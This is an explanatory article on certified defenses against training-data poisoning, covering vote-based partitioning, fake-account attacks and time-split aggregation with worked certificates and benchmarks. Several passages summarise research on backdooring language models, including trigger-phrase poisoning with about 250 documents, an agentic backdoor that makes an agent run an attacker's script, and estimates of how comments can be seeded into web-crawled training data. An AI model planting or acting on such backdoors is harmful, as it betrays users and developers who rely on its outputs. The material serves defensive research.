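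In SafeNet, each owner trains a model on its own data, and the servers only run the vote. Each owner's data is one part of the partition, so no hash is needed to divide it. If the models of 20 owners vote unanimously and an attacker then poisons nine of the owners, the original prediction still wins by at least 11 to nine. Chaudhari and colleagues tested attackers who controlled up to nine owners. Training was 39 times faster than with one existing framework, because each owner trains outside the secure computation.

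Before the vote, SafeNet's servers drop any model whose accuracy is too low on validation data pooled from every owner. A poisoned owner could try to use its share of this data to get honest models removed. If it succeeded, one source would affect several votes. Chaudhari and colleagues say their design tolerates poisoned validation data.

Voting is one of several ways to limit a source's influence. In federated averaging, participants train on their own data while a server repeatedly averages their models. Levine and Feizi note that this resembles DPA, except that DPA trains its models independently and combines only their final outputs. Without a defense in the averaging step, each participant can directly influence the shared model.

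Instead of averaging contributions, a server can combine them with a rule that resists extreme values, such as a type of median. Hoang (*The poison of dimensionality*, 2024) argues that if such a rule gives each source one contribution, security depends on the fraction of users who poison, not on how much they post. However, he proves that these rules can fail for large models when each contribution is a single item. With one poisoned item per 100 honest ones, a linear model with about 1.7 million parameters can be vulnerable. The poisoners can then choose a model in advance and make it a point at which training stops. The proof assumes plenty of honest data with no preferred direction, and its extension to sources is a conjecture. A vote among separate models has no such limit on model size, because the proof of its guarantee treats the models as black boxes.

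### Fake accounts

A certificate against ten compromised accounts offers little protection if an attacker can open eleven. Security researchers call opening many accounts in this way a Sybil attack. When accounts are free, one person can spread 100 items over 100 accounts, and hashing by account then gives no more protection than hashing by content.

The unit should therefore be something that is expensive to create in large numbers. A website owner can usually create any number of subdomains for free, so the defender should hash the registered domain. If one company owns 40 domains, the defender can hash the company's name, so that a breach of its systems changes one part instead of up to 40. For user accounts, the defender might require a payment or proof of identity. If each verified account costs an attacker $20, a certificate that tolerates ten malicious accounts means that a successful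 attack needs at least 11, which cost $220.

When verification is imperfect, the defender has to estimate how many false identities an attacker could obtain, and the proof doesn't help with that estimate. SafeNet avoids this problem because its participants are a fixed group of known organisations, but a company that collects text from the open web has no fixed list of known sources.

Broader units also leave fewer sources to divide. Splitting a data set from 20 companies by company gives at most 20 useful parts, so the certificate can cover at most ten poisoned companies.

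### Unequal sources

Contributors rarely supply equal amounts of data. Suppose a data set comes from 10,000 websites, and each site's size is inversely proportional to its rank, so that the second largest has half as much data as the largest. The largest site then holds about 10% of the data, and the top five together hold 23%. With 50 parts, an average part holds 2%, so each of the top five sites is larger than an average part.

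Those five sites usually land in five different parts, whose models cast only five of the 50 votes despite having a large share of the data. The other 45 models train on about three quarters of the data that an even split would give them. Their accuracy falls, which reduces the vote margins that the certificate depends on.

The simplest remedy is to cap the number of items kept from each source, for example by keeping those with the lowest hash values. This is safe because the selection depends only on that source's own items, but it discards data.

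Alternatively, the defender can divide a large source among several parts and charge for it accordingly. If source $s$ reaches $w_s$ parts, an attack on a set $A$ of sources cannot change the prediction as long as

$$\sum_{s\in A} w_s\le\bar\rho(x)$$

where $\bar\rho(x)$ is half the vote margin, rounded down after the tie correction. If the largest site reaches five parts, a lead of 20 votes covers that site and five small ones. The defender must fix the numbers $w_s$ in advance or from trusted data. If they depended on how much each source currently posts, an attacker could take over a small site, flood it with material and so gain access to many more parts.

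Even if the parts were equal in size, their content could still differ. If a children's hospital and a sports clinic supply X-rays to different parts, the resulting models may disagree about the same image even though both sources are honest, and every disagreement reduces the winning label's lead. Hoang cites an earlier proof that differences between honest users also make shared models more vulnerable to poisoning. Chaudhari and colleagues tested SafeNet on unequally distributed data and report that it kept its advantages in many of those settings. Splitting by source works best when each part contains many sources, because each model then trains on a mixture, and worst when a few large contributors each represent a different population.

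## Splitting by collection time and the guarantee it gives

All the certificates so far assume a limit on how many examples, labels, edges, columns or accounts the attacker changes. Such a limit is hard to justify on the open web, where someone who can post for free can post more items than any vote can certify against.

### How many documents a backdoor needs

Experiments on language models suggest that an attacker may need very few poisoned documents, and no more for a large model than for a small one. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Their standard setup used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100,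 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then a fixed trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. A model that learns this backdoor writes normally until the trigger appears in its prompt, and then produces gibberish.

With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed at every model size. With 250, it worked at all four sizes, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models, including some on half or double the usual amount of text, which also made little difference. They saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant.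 Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how well a given number of poisoned ones worked.

To certify a prediction against 250 inserted documents, the winner needs a lead of 500 votes, or 501 if the runner-up would win a tie, so even a unanimous ensemble would need 500 models. Splitting 260 billion tokens among them would give each model 520 million, enough for 26 million parameters at the same ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. The smallest model in the study had 600 million parameters. If the winner led by only 20 percentage points, the defender would need 2,500 models with 104 million tokens each. For backdoors, the guarantee also assumes, as Wang and Feizi require, that the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data.

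The certificate is pessimistic here, since it assumes one document can flip a model, while in these experiments 100 documents weren't enough. Splitting the same text 24 ways would give each model about 11 billion tokens, close to what the smallest models in the study received. If each of the 24 also needed about 250 poisoned documents, an attacker would need about 3,250 documents to poison 13 models and overturn a unanimous vote. Splitting the data probably does increase the number of documents this attack needs, but a determined attacker could still supply them, and the increase isn't proven.

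The number of poisoned examples an attack needs also depends on what the attacker wants. *The 'Sure' Trap* puts the threshold for one fine-tuning backdoor at about 50 examples, in data sets of 1,000 to 10,000. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor in the tool calls of an AI agent, a model that can run programs. Across 161 fine-tuning runs, no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples planted the backdoor, even when 750 made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Clean data can also help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a model trained only on 5,000 poisoned examples never showed the planted behaviour, answering in German when the user's name was Michael. With a training set of 30,000 examples, the rate of that behaviour peaked at 58.7%, when 30% of the examples were poisoned.

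Harder backdoors seem to need far more poisoned documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent download and run an attacker's script by poisoning only the pretraining data and keeping all later training clean. They counted a test prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command. With 2,500 poisoned documents in a corpus of 100 billion tokens, a rare trigger string worked on 1.4% of prompts. With about 500,000, or 0.1% of the corpus, it worked on 20%, and a trigger made of ordinary file paths worked on 92.7%. The smallest amounts of poison were each tested in a single, noisy run, so it is hard to say how the success rate rises in between. Anthropic, which ran the 250-document study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, also says it is unclear whether a constant number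 of poisoned documents is enough for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

An attacker who only wants to make the model worse at everything, by contrast, has to post more as the corpus grows. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that a language model's overall loss of quality on clean text grows roughly as a power of the poisoned share of its training data. This doesn't help a certificate that counts documents, since withstanding 500,000 poisoned documents would take a lead of a million votes.

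Getting documents into the training data is the harder part of the attack, but it looks feasible. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment posted on a random web page would end up in a training set. Of 181,857 crawled pages, 3.4% had comment sections. In simulation, 71.9% of injected comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages passed the quality filters that developers use. Multiplying these rates gives about 0.13%. An attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data, and 2.5 million to get 3,250. Graf and colleagues think automated posting can reach up to a million pages.

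Anthropic argues that an attacker's main obstacle has always been access to data that a developer will collect, not the number of documents, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make the page longer. Access often has a beginning and an end. A hijacked website goes back to its owner, a platform bans a network of fake accounts, and someone who wants to influence what a model says about a new product has no reason to start years before the product exists. A certificate can use these time limits if the partition rule splits data by collection time.

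### Birth date, earliness and duration

In another 2023 paper, Wang and Feizi proposed measuring poisoning attacks by time instead of volume. Each training item has a birth date, the time when it became available for collection. The defender divides the calendar into equal periods, such as months, numbered from 1 to $T$, where $T$ is the last period before the model goes into use. The function $b(z)$ gives the period that contains the birth date of item $z$.

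Suppose the attacker inserts, removes or alters some items, and let $s$ be the earliest birth period among them and $e$ the latest. The attack then has

$$\text{earliness}=T-s+1,\qquad \text{duration}=e-s+1$$

Earliness is how long before the end of data collection the attack began, and duration is the time from the first poisoned item to the last. Neither formula includes the number of poisoned items, so the guarantee holds even if the attacker poisons everything collected within the allowed time.

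In the timeline below, data collection ends with period 12, and the attacker posts in periods 6 and 8.

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker posts | | | | | | ● | | ● | | | | |
| Model of this period changes, n = 1 | | | | | | ● | | ● | | | | |
| Model of this period changes, n = 3 | | | | | | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | | |

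The earliness is 12 − 6 + 1 = 7 periods. The duration is 8 − 6 + 1 = 3 periods, because the quiet period in the middle counts. The last two rows belong to the defense described below.

An attack never lasts longer than the time since it began, so its duration is at most its earliness. The two are equal when the attacker is still posting in the final period, but duration can be much smaller if the attack ended long ago. With monthly periods, a one-day campaign three years ago has a duration of one month and an earliness of about 36 months.

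Because periods have fixed boundaries, an attack can overlap one more period than its length suggests. An attack from mid-January to mid-February lasts one month but overlaps two calendar months. A guarantee against a duration of eight monthly periods therefore covers any attack of up to seven months, whenever it starts.

*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) uses a related measure for models that learn a sequence of tasks. It describes an attacker partly by the number of tasks it can poison, which need not be consecutive, but it also limits how strongly the attacker can change each one. Wang and Feizi's model does not limit the strength of the changes.

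### Temporal aggregation

The defense that goes with these measures, temporal aggregation, is a vote among models trained on different stretches of time. At the end of each period the defender trains one new model on the data of the last $n$ periods, where $n$ is the base coverage. The model trained at the end of period $i$ sees

$$P_i=\{\,z : i-n+1\le b(z)\le i\,\}$$

To classify an input, the defender takes a vote among the latest $k$ models, from model $T-k+1$ to model $T$. The class with the most votes wins, and ties are broken as in DPA. Each training item reaches one model when $n=1$ and up to three when $n=3$. The vote depends only on the latest $k+n-1$ periods of data.

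In each period, the defender trains one new model, drops the oldest from the vote, and leaves the rest unchanged. Under a content hash, new data lands in every part, so the defender has to retrain all $k$ models to keep the ensemble current.

The rule assigns each item by its own date, so the only trusted data it needs are dates that the attacker cannot forge. The periods must also have fixed calendar boundaries, because equal-sized blocks cut from a list sorted by date would shift with every insertion. With fixed boundaries, a million posts on one day make one period very large and leave the others unchanged.

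### The guarantee against late attacks

In an attack of earliness $\tau$, all the poison lies in the last $\tau$ periods. A model trained before those periods began cannot have trained on any of it. The attack can therefore change at most the latest $\tau$ models, regardless of how many periods of data each model covers (the base coverage).

Let $c$ be the winning class and let $u_c$ be its votes among the oldest $k-\tau$ models, which the attack cannot reach. The prediction is certified against earliness $\tau$ if, for every other class $c'$,

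$$u_c\ \ge\ u_{c'}+\tau+\mathbb{1}[c'<c]$$

The proof assumes the attacker controls all $\tau$ reachable votes. The strongest attack gives them all to a single rival class, leaving the winner with only the votes of models the attacker can't reach. If the winner still has at least as many votes as any such rival, or at least one more where the rival would win a tie, no attack of this earliness can succeed. The defender starts at $\tau=1$ and raises $\tau$ until this condition fails for some class. It then fails for every larger $\tau$ too, since giving the attacker control of another model never helps the winner.

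Data older than the last $\tau$ periods counts as trusted under the general theorem. The defender could therefore train each model on all the data collected up to that model's date, and the same votes would give the same guarantee against late attacks. These models would have far more data than the members of any other ensemble in this family.

### The guarantee against short attacks

Training every model on the whole history gives up protection against old attacks, because a single day poisoned three years ago would be in the training data of every model in the vote. Keeping that protection requires limiting how much of the history each model trains on.

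Take an attack of duration $\tau$, which runs from period $s$ to period $e=s+\tau-1$. Model $i$ trains on periods $i-n+1$ to $i$. It contains poison only if it was trained no earlier than $s$ and if its window reaches back at least as far as $e$, so

$$s\ \le\ i\ \le\ e+n-1$$

This allows $\tau+n-1$ consecutive values of $i$. In the timeline above, with $n=3$, the attack of duration three changes five models, numbers 6 to 10. Fewer models change when part of this block falls outside the vote, for example because the attack is very recent.

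The defender doesn't know when the attack took place and has to check every position. Let $B$ be a block of $\tau+n-1$ consecutive models, and let $u_c(B)$ count the votes for class $c$ outside that block. The prediction is certified against duration $\tau$ if, for every block $B$ and every other class $c'$,

$$u_c(B)\ \ge\ u_{c'}(B)+(\tau+n-1)+\mathbb{1}[c'<c]$$

The same proof applies to each block in turn. The most an attacker can do by attacking a block is turn all of its votes to one rival, and the inequality covers that case.

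Both conditions allow at least as many corrupted models as the usual limit of half the vote lead, because the attacker can only corrupt a consecutive run of models, which may include some that already vote for the rival class.

### A worked example

Suppose a defender collects data monthly and lets the latest 24 models vote, with $n=1$. On some input, 20 models vote "safe" and 4 vote "spam", so "safe" leads by 16 votes. Ties go to "safe".

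If the four models that vote "spam" are the oldest, an attack on the last $\tau$ months turns $\tau$ "safe" votes into "spam", leaving $20-\tau$ votes for "safe" and $4+\tau$ for "spam". At eight months the vote is 12 to 12 and "safe" wins the tie, but at nine "spam" wins 13 to 11. The prediction is therefore certified against attacks on up to the last eight months.

If the dissenters are instead the four newest models, an attacker gains nothing by poisoning the last four months, since those models already vote "spam". Each earlier month they poison moves one vote from "safe" to "spam", so after $\tau \geq 4$ months the count is $24-\tau$ to $\tau$. The vote ties at twelve months, the upper limit of k/2 for 24 models.

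The certificate against short attacks is eight months in both cases. The 20 "safe" models are consecutive either way, so the attacker can place the poisoned months where each takes a vote from the winner. If the dissenters were scattered, for example as models 5, 10, 15 and 20 counting from the oldest, any ten models in a row would include two of them. Ten poisoned months would then flip only eight votes, and both certificates would rise to ten months.

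If each model instead trains on three months of data and the votes stay the same, a one-month attack reaches three models, and an attack of $\tau$ months reaches $\tau+2$. Eight changed models therefore correspond to a six-month attack.

| Position of the four dissenters | Late attacks, any n | Short attacks, n = 1 | Short attacks, n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest models | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Newest models | 12 | 8 | 6 |
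| Every fifth model | 10 | 10 | 8 |

Tripling the data per model reduces protection against short attacks by two months. Although every item now reaches three models, protection does not fall to a third, because neighbouring months share most of the models they reach. Six poisoned months in a row reach eight models. Six poisoned months far apart could reach 18, but by the definition of duration they would count as one very long attack.

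### What the same vote proves about single items

With $n=1$, temporal aggregation is also an ordinary partition, in which each item sits in exactly one part. The general theorem therefore applies with a spread of one, and the 16-vote lead certifies the prediction against half that number, eight poisoned items, whatever their dates. The guarantee also covers unlimited poisoning within any eight of the 24 months.

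A content hash with 24 parts and the same 20 to 4 vote would also certify eight items, but the two splits differ when an attacker posts many documents at once. Someone who knows the hash can write nine documents in an afternoon, each aimed at a different model that votes "safe", and the hash certificate, which covers only eight, no longer applies. An attacker who doesn't know the hash would need about 91 random posts on average to reach all 24 parts. Under the time split, any number of documents posted on the same day can change only one vote.

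If an attacker places all 250 documents of Souly and colleagues within one month, one of the 24 models will probably learn the backdoor, and the other 23 will be unaffected. The 500,000 documents in the experiment by Hu and colleagues would also change only one vote if they all appeared in one month, even though their large share of that month's data might ruin its model entirely.

The time split is weak against a patient attacker, who can exceed the certificate's limit by posting one document in each of nine different months. Nine documents also exceed the limit under the hash split. In practice, one document would almost never flip a model's vote. If each monthly model needed 250, as the language models did, the attacker would have to post 2,250 documents over nine months without being noticed.

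With the same vote counts, a time split with $n=1$ gives every guarantee that a content hash gives, plus one against attacks concentrated in a short period. Assuming the same counts favors the time split, because its models trained on old data are out of date. As $n$ grows, the protection against single items shrinks faster than the protection against short attacks. At $n=3$ one item can affect three models, so a prediction that tolerates eight changed votes is protected against only two items at arbitrary dates.

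The two kinds of rule can also be combined. A defender with enough data could split each month by content hash into five parts and train one model on each, for 120 models over 24 months. If the vote were again five to one, 100 against 20, half the lead would be 40 votes. A poisoned month could change up to five votes, and a single poisoned item could change one. The prediction would then be safe against eight fully poisoned months, 40 poisoned items from any dates, or a mixture such as three months and 25 items. Each model would train on only a fifth of a month's data, though, so the vote would probably be less one-sided.

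### Keeping recent data out of old models

The proofs assume that old models were trained without recent data. As with the other partition rules, anything the models share can leak poison into them, so a spam filter or pretrained network updated last month can carry last month's poison into every vote. A shared component doesn't weaken the guarantee against late attacks if its training data ends before the attack begins. In the example with an eight-month certificate, that data needs to be at least eight months old.

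If the defender stores each model when it is trained and never changes it, the guarantee against late attacks doesn't require repeatable training. An attack cannot change models stored before it began. Protection against short attacks still requires fixed random seeds, because it also covers models trained after the attack ended.

*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) develops certificates specifically for attackers who adapt while a model is learning. The proof for the vote makes no assumption about the attacker's strategy, so it already covers an attacker who watches each new model and adjusts the next batch of poison.

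Poison that spreads by itself is a more serious problem, because the theorems compare the collected data with what the defender would have collected without the attack. Suppose someone plants a false claim in March and stops, and other websites repeat it until June. The copies would not exist without the attack, so they count as poison too, and the duration is four months even though the attacker worked for one. A deployed model can prolong an attack in the same way if people publish its answers and the defender collects them later.

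Once an attack has ended, its effect on the vote disappears on a fixed schedule. The last affected model is trained at the end of period $e+n-1$ and leaves the vote $k$ periods later. With 24 monthly models and $n=1$, a month of poison affects one vote for two years and then has no effect. A single model that continues to train on clean data has no such schedule. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switched a 6.9-billion-parameter model's answers from English to German, then continued training the model on clean text. The backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison, and they could not explain this dependence from the three mixtures they tried.

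## What the time split costs in accuracy and protects in tests

When 24 monthly models vote, the oldest was trained on data two years older than the items it classifies. How much this lowers accuracy depends on the data, and the only direct measurements come from a benchmark that Wang and Feizi published with the guarantee.

### The headline benchmark

The benchmark uses the News Category dataset, which contains 191,939 headlines published over 71 months by the news site HuffPost. The task is to predict which of 41 categories, or sections of the site, a headline appeared in. The defender updates the model every month. Testing starts in month 36 and covers 91,329 headlines. The 35 months before that are exactly the history required for 24 models that each cover 12 months.

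All the base classifiers share a frozen copy of RoBERTa, a language model released in 2019, which turns each headline into a list of numbers. Each base classifier is a single linear layer trained on those numbers. Such a layer trains quickly, which helped Wang and Feizi test 20 combinations of the base coverage n and the number of voters k.

An average month has about 2,700 headlines, which would be 66 per category if the categories were equally common. A model trained on one month of headlines classified 54.09% of the test headlines correctly, compared with about 2.4% for uniform random guessing among the 41 categories.

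With n = 1 and k = 24, the vote certified a sizable share of the test headlines against attacks that began 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted 6 to 9 months. The 8 to 11 months is close to the 12-month ceiling for 24 voters. An attacker could replace every headline from that period, roughly 22,000 to 30,000 in total, without changing these predictions. Splitting the data into 24 parts by content hash could certify a prediction against at most 12 inserted headlines.

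A certificate of 11 months requires the winner to lead by at least 11 votes among the 13 oldest models, so at most one of them can vote for the runner-up. Each of these models learned from a single month of headlines, published 12 to 24 months before the headline it classifies. For many headlines, then, models trained on different months of old news nearly all give the same answer.

### What n and k change

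Unlike in DPA, raising k in a time split doesn't shrink each model's training set. It adds models that are as well trained as the others, but on older data.

Raising n gives each model more examples but lowers the protection against short attacks. If all k models agree, k is even and the winner takes ties, the longest short attack that the vote can withstand is

$$\tau_{\max}=\frac{k}{2}-n+1$$

because an attack of τ months reaches τ + n − 1 models, and those may be at most half the voters. The limit for late attacks is k/2 whatever the value of n. The table gives these ceilings in months. They follow from the theorems, and real votes, which are seldom unanimous, fall below them.

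| Months of data per model (n) | Short attack, k = 12 | Short attack, k = 24 | Late attack, k = 12 | Late attack, k = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 12 |
| 6 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| 12 | none | 1 | 6 | 12 |

A defender who fears only recent attacks can therefore choose n for accuracy alone. With n = 12, though, even 24 unanimous models can withstand an attack lasting at most one month.

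### Drift

Drift is change in the data over time. New names and topics appear in headlines, some categories become more common, and editors may start to file the same kind of story under a different heading. Drift affects every partition rule, but only the time split makes some models learn exclusively from old data.

More training data can lower accuracy in this benchmark, though it usually helps. When Wang and Feizi widened the training window from one month to 12, accuracy on the category WORLD NEWS fell from 59.00% to 25.56%, while accuracy on COLLEGE rose from 42.30% to 57.28%. COLLEGE probably gains because one month contains too few examples of it. Extra data from an unchanging source would not have halved the accuracy on WORLD NEWS, so the model must have learned something from the older months that no longer held.

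A change in the site's sections would have this effect. If editors used to file foreign news in another section, the model learns the wrong label for a new headline about an election abroad from an old one. HuffPost's sections did change a great deal. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of data that drifts over time, keeps only the 11 HuffPost categories that appear in every year.

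Suppose editors rename a section, and 24 models vote, each trained on one month of data. After six months, 18 of them still vote for the old heading because their training data predates the change. Even if every new model learns the change perfectly, the new heading can win only after 12 or 13 months, depending on the tie rule. With 12 models, this takes six or seven months.

A content hash over the same 24 months would give each of its 24 models about one month's worth of headlines, drawn from all dates. Six months after a sudden renaming, every model would have seen the new heading, but about three quarters of the foreign stories in its training data would still carry the old one. Most of the models would probably keep voting for the old heading until about half their data was new, so the hash might adapt just as slowly as the time split.

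Hashing does better when new data adds to the old data without contradicting it. If a politician became prominent six months ago, each hash model was probably trained on a few headlines with her name. Under the time split, 18 of the 24 models were trained on none. They predict the section from the other words alone, and their votes may spread across sections, which would shrink the winning section's lead.

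Part of this cost is unavoidable. A prediction certified against attacks on the last eight months would be the same whatever data those months contained, so it can't depend on anything that changed during them, even if the data is honest. The proof allows for unlimited poison in that period, and the vote can't distinguish a real change in usage from a poisoned one.

### How fast data drifts elsewhere

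Renamed categories explain only part of the problem with headlines. Yao and colleagues trained a small language model on headlines up to 2015, in the 11 categories that lasted, and tested it on later ones. Accuracy was 79.40% on held-out headlines from the training years and 70.42% on the later ones, so drift lowered accuracy by about nine points even though the categories had not disappeared. These figures are much higher than 54.09% partly because the task has 11 categories instead of 41 and the model had years of data. On the titles of scientific papers, the corresponding accuracies were 53.78% and 45.94%.

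Yao and colleagues also tried methods meant to make models more robust to such changes, including several that look for patterns that stay the same over time, but none was consistently better than ordinary training. Updating a model step by step did help on paper titles, raising accuracy on later papers from 45.94% to about 50%, probably because this gives the most recent data more influence. A time split would instead give every stored month an equal vote.

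The closest measurement for language models comes from Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*. They took three large collections of web text and pretrained a separate model of 411 million parameters on each year, which is how a defender would build the voters of a time split with yearly periods and n = 1. If $L(s,t)$ is the loss on text from year $t$ of the model trained on year $s$, the cost of using the wrong year is

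$$\Delta L(s,t)=L(s,t)-L(t,t)$$

Subtracting $L(t,t)$ removes the effect of some years' text being harder to predict than others'. The remaining difference was smallest for neighbouring years and grew smoothly with the gap. It was also larger when the test text was newer than the training text than when it was older. The voters of a time split are always tested on text newer than their training text, so they always fall in the case with the larger difference.

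Some of the drift came from how the text was collected. In 2017, Common Crawl, the web archive that all three collections draw on, widened its coverage. The number of distinct websites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two, and the content changed more sharply that year than in any other. A defender who adds new sources may therefore suddenly make the older voters outdated, even if the world has not changed.

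### What the frozen encoder hides

The headline benchmark probably understates drift for models trained from scratch. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained models on all data up to a given date and tested them on later periods. On portraits from American school yearbooks, the best image networks were about 92.8% accurate on years up to the training cutoff but lost nearly 14 percentage points on later years. Linear layers on frozen, pretrained image encoders lost only 7.9 to 10.4 points, but they started out less accurate.

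Their text experiments used RoBERTa, as the headline benchmark did. Several kinds of network, trained on its frozen features to sort scientific papers into seven subjects, lost only 2.7 to 3.4 points on later papers, on a scale where 100 is a perfect ranking. Holzinger and Colletti attribute this small loss to the encoder having already learned the vocabulary. On Amazon reviews, models trained on the same features drifted more, and those trained on the earliest reviews drifted most.

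A newer encoder may hide drift almost completely. In *Learning to Query History* (2026), classifiers trained on Amazon reviews from before 2014 showed no significant decline on reviews up to 2023. The paper suggests that the text encoder may have learned from data written after 2014. To create a shift large enough to study, the experimenters had to lower the threshold for a positive review from three stars before 2014 to one star afterwards.

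The headline benchmark has this problem too. Its headlines start in 2012, so the first test month falls around 2015, about four years before RoBERTa came out. A real defender then would have had an older encoder with no knowledge of later names and events. The 24 voters might have disagreed more, which would have shortened their certificates.

Updating the encoder would give fresher features, but because the encoder is shared, recent poison could affect every vote. An encoder old enough to be safe against an eight-month attack also misses at least eight months of new vocabulary. The benchmark measured neither effect because it used a single encoder and treated it as trusted.

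### Running costs

In the headline benchmark with n = 1, each monthly update of the time split trains one linear layer on about 2,700 headlines, while a hash ensemble covering the same 24 months trains 24 layers on 65,000 headlines in total. At n = 12, the time split trains on half as much data as the hash ensemble each month. The defender also needs to keep only the latest n months of data, because the older models are already trained, but to check or rebuild those models, the defender must keep the older data too.

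If each of the k voters were a full-size network, classification would take k times as much compute as with one model. In the headline benchmark, the ensemble adds almost no compute because RoBERTa processes each headline once and then 24 linear layers vote. Narrower networks, which Wang and Feizi used on ImageNet, would also reduce the compute, but they suit a time split less well when each period contains a lot of data, since a model trained on a whole year of web text may need to be large.

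### Choosing n and k in practice

Thomas and colleagues offer some evidence on how far back a model's training data should reach. They fine-tuned a language model to classify the causes of software vulnerabilities, using the same number of labelled examples either from the most recent year or from all earlier years. Training on the recent examples gave 2.63 percentage points more accuracy on the following year's data, on average. Because the number of examples was equal, this gain reflects only their age. Widening n adds more examples but also older ones, which is why COLLEGE could improve while WORLD NEWS got worse.

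A pretraining experiment compared using all the web text up to a certain date with using only the last five years of it. The five-year window usually did better on the next year's web text and medical papers, but there was no clear winner on papers from arXiv, a preprint server. The best window depends on the subject, so a defender has to test it. Choosing by the most recent year's evaluation gave the better of the two options in 97% of cases. On web text, choosing by a five-year-old evaluation did so in only 51%, about the same as chance.

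If a defender chooses n and k by testing on the newest data, someone who poisoned last month's data can influence the choice. The same problem arises when a defender uses untrusted validation data to choose a grouping of features. To keep a guarantee against attacks on the last eight months, the defender can choose n and k using data at least eight months old, which is still much newer than the five-year-old evaluations that failed. This doesn't protect the choice against a short attack at an unknown date, so a defender worried about such attacks should choose n and k once, on data they trust, and keep them fixed.

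Because of drift, the defender might also want to give newer models more votes. The proof still holds with fixed weights, but a late attacker reaches the newest models first. If the latest eight of 24 models had two votes each, they would hold 16 of 32 votes instead of eight of 24. At best, the ensemble could then survive an eight-month attack only if the other 16 models voted unanimously, whereas with equal votes the winner needs only 12 of those 16.

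### Tests since 2023

Searches of arXiv and the web found no later paper that repeats the headline benchmark, extends temporal aggregation or attacks it, though one may exist. Wang and Feizi ran no attacks either. The certificates don't depend on attacks, but without them nobody knows how many poisoned headlines in a month it takes to change the predictions of that month's model.

*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* calls the time-based threat model the closest earlier setting to its own. It objects that the attacker there poisons stored data in one shot and never reacts to the model, although the proof for the vote covers attackers who do. The paper's own certificates instead bound the long-run average damage when each new data point has a fixed probability of being poisoned, for as long as the system runs. So far they work for estimating an average and for simple two-class models.

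Research on continual learning, in which one model learns a sequence of tasks, has come closer to addressing short attacks. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* describes a defense that checks each task against the previous one and proves that learning still converges if the number of poisoned tasks grows more slowly than the total number of tasks. The proof still assumes a limit on the strength of each attack.

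*Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) removes that limit on the attacker's side. Its attacker can poison all of one small task without anyone noticing immediately. Most standard defenses don't suit this case, because they assume that only a small fraction of the training data is bad. Under the time split, this attack lasts one period, and with n = 1 it would change one vote. But voting could replace the single model only if all the tasks shared the same classes. If each task introduced new classes, only the models trained on that task could recognise them, and the other models would outvote those.

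## When collection dates can be trusted

The temporal guarantee replaces a limit on the number of poisoned items with an assumption about their dates, which *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) calls the partial reliability of birth dates. An attacker who starts in month $t_0$ and stops in month $t_1$ may insert or remove any number of items, but only items with birth dates from $t_0$ to $t_1$.

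The assumption concerns only the items the attacker touches. Honest items may have wrong dates, as long as they would have the same dates without the attack. These errors may reduce accuracy, but the certificate remains valid.

### What the attacker may still do

An attacker can choose when to post, and so which month's model receives the poison, but the proof already allows for the worst choice. An attacker can also give a clean item a later date by blocking its upload and submitting it later. This counts as a removal at the original date and an insertion at the new one, so blocking a post in March and submitting it in May is an attack lasting three months.

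The condition on removals is easy to overlook. Suppose a defender builds a data set in December by downloading everything posted that year, but someone who took over a website in November has deleted its posts from February. The assumption fails because the attack removed data dated months before it began. A defender who had saved the posts every month would still have the ones from February.

### Where dates come from

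A web page usually states its own publication date, which is as reliable as the person who runs the site. In the headline benchmark, an outsider might get a poisoned headline into HuffPost but could not choose its publication date, which HuffPost sets. But someone who owns a website can put any date on its pages.

Stated dates are often misleading even when nobody is attacking. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports Google searches for pages from before a cutoff date, using 393 forecasting questions. Of the 38,879 pages fetched, 33.2% contained information from after the cutoff. One page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. The share was 46.3% for cutoffs in 2021 and 26.6% for cutoffs in 2025, probably because older pages have had more time to change. A language model judged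 whether pages contained later information, and the share in a general web crawl may differ.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that site owners often update a page without changing its date. Sidebars and comments also add new text to old articles. Search engines can do little to correct this. According to *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026), they assign each address a single estimated date, which may come from the page's creation, its first indexing or a date in its text.

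A platform's upload date is harder to forge, because the platform's clock sets it. It can still be misleading if users can edit an old post without changing its date.

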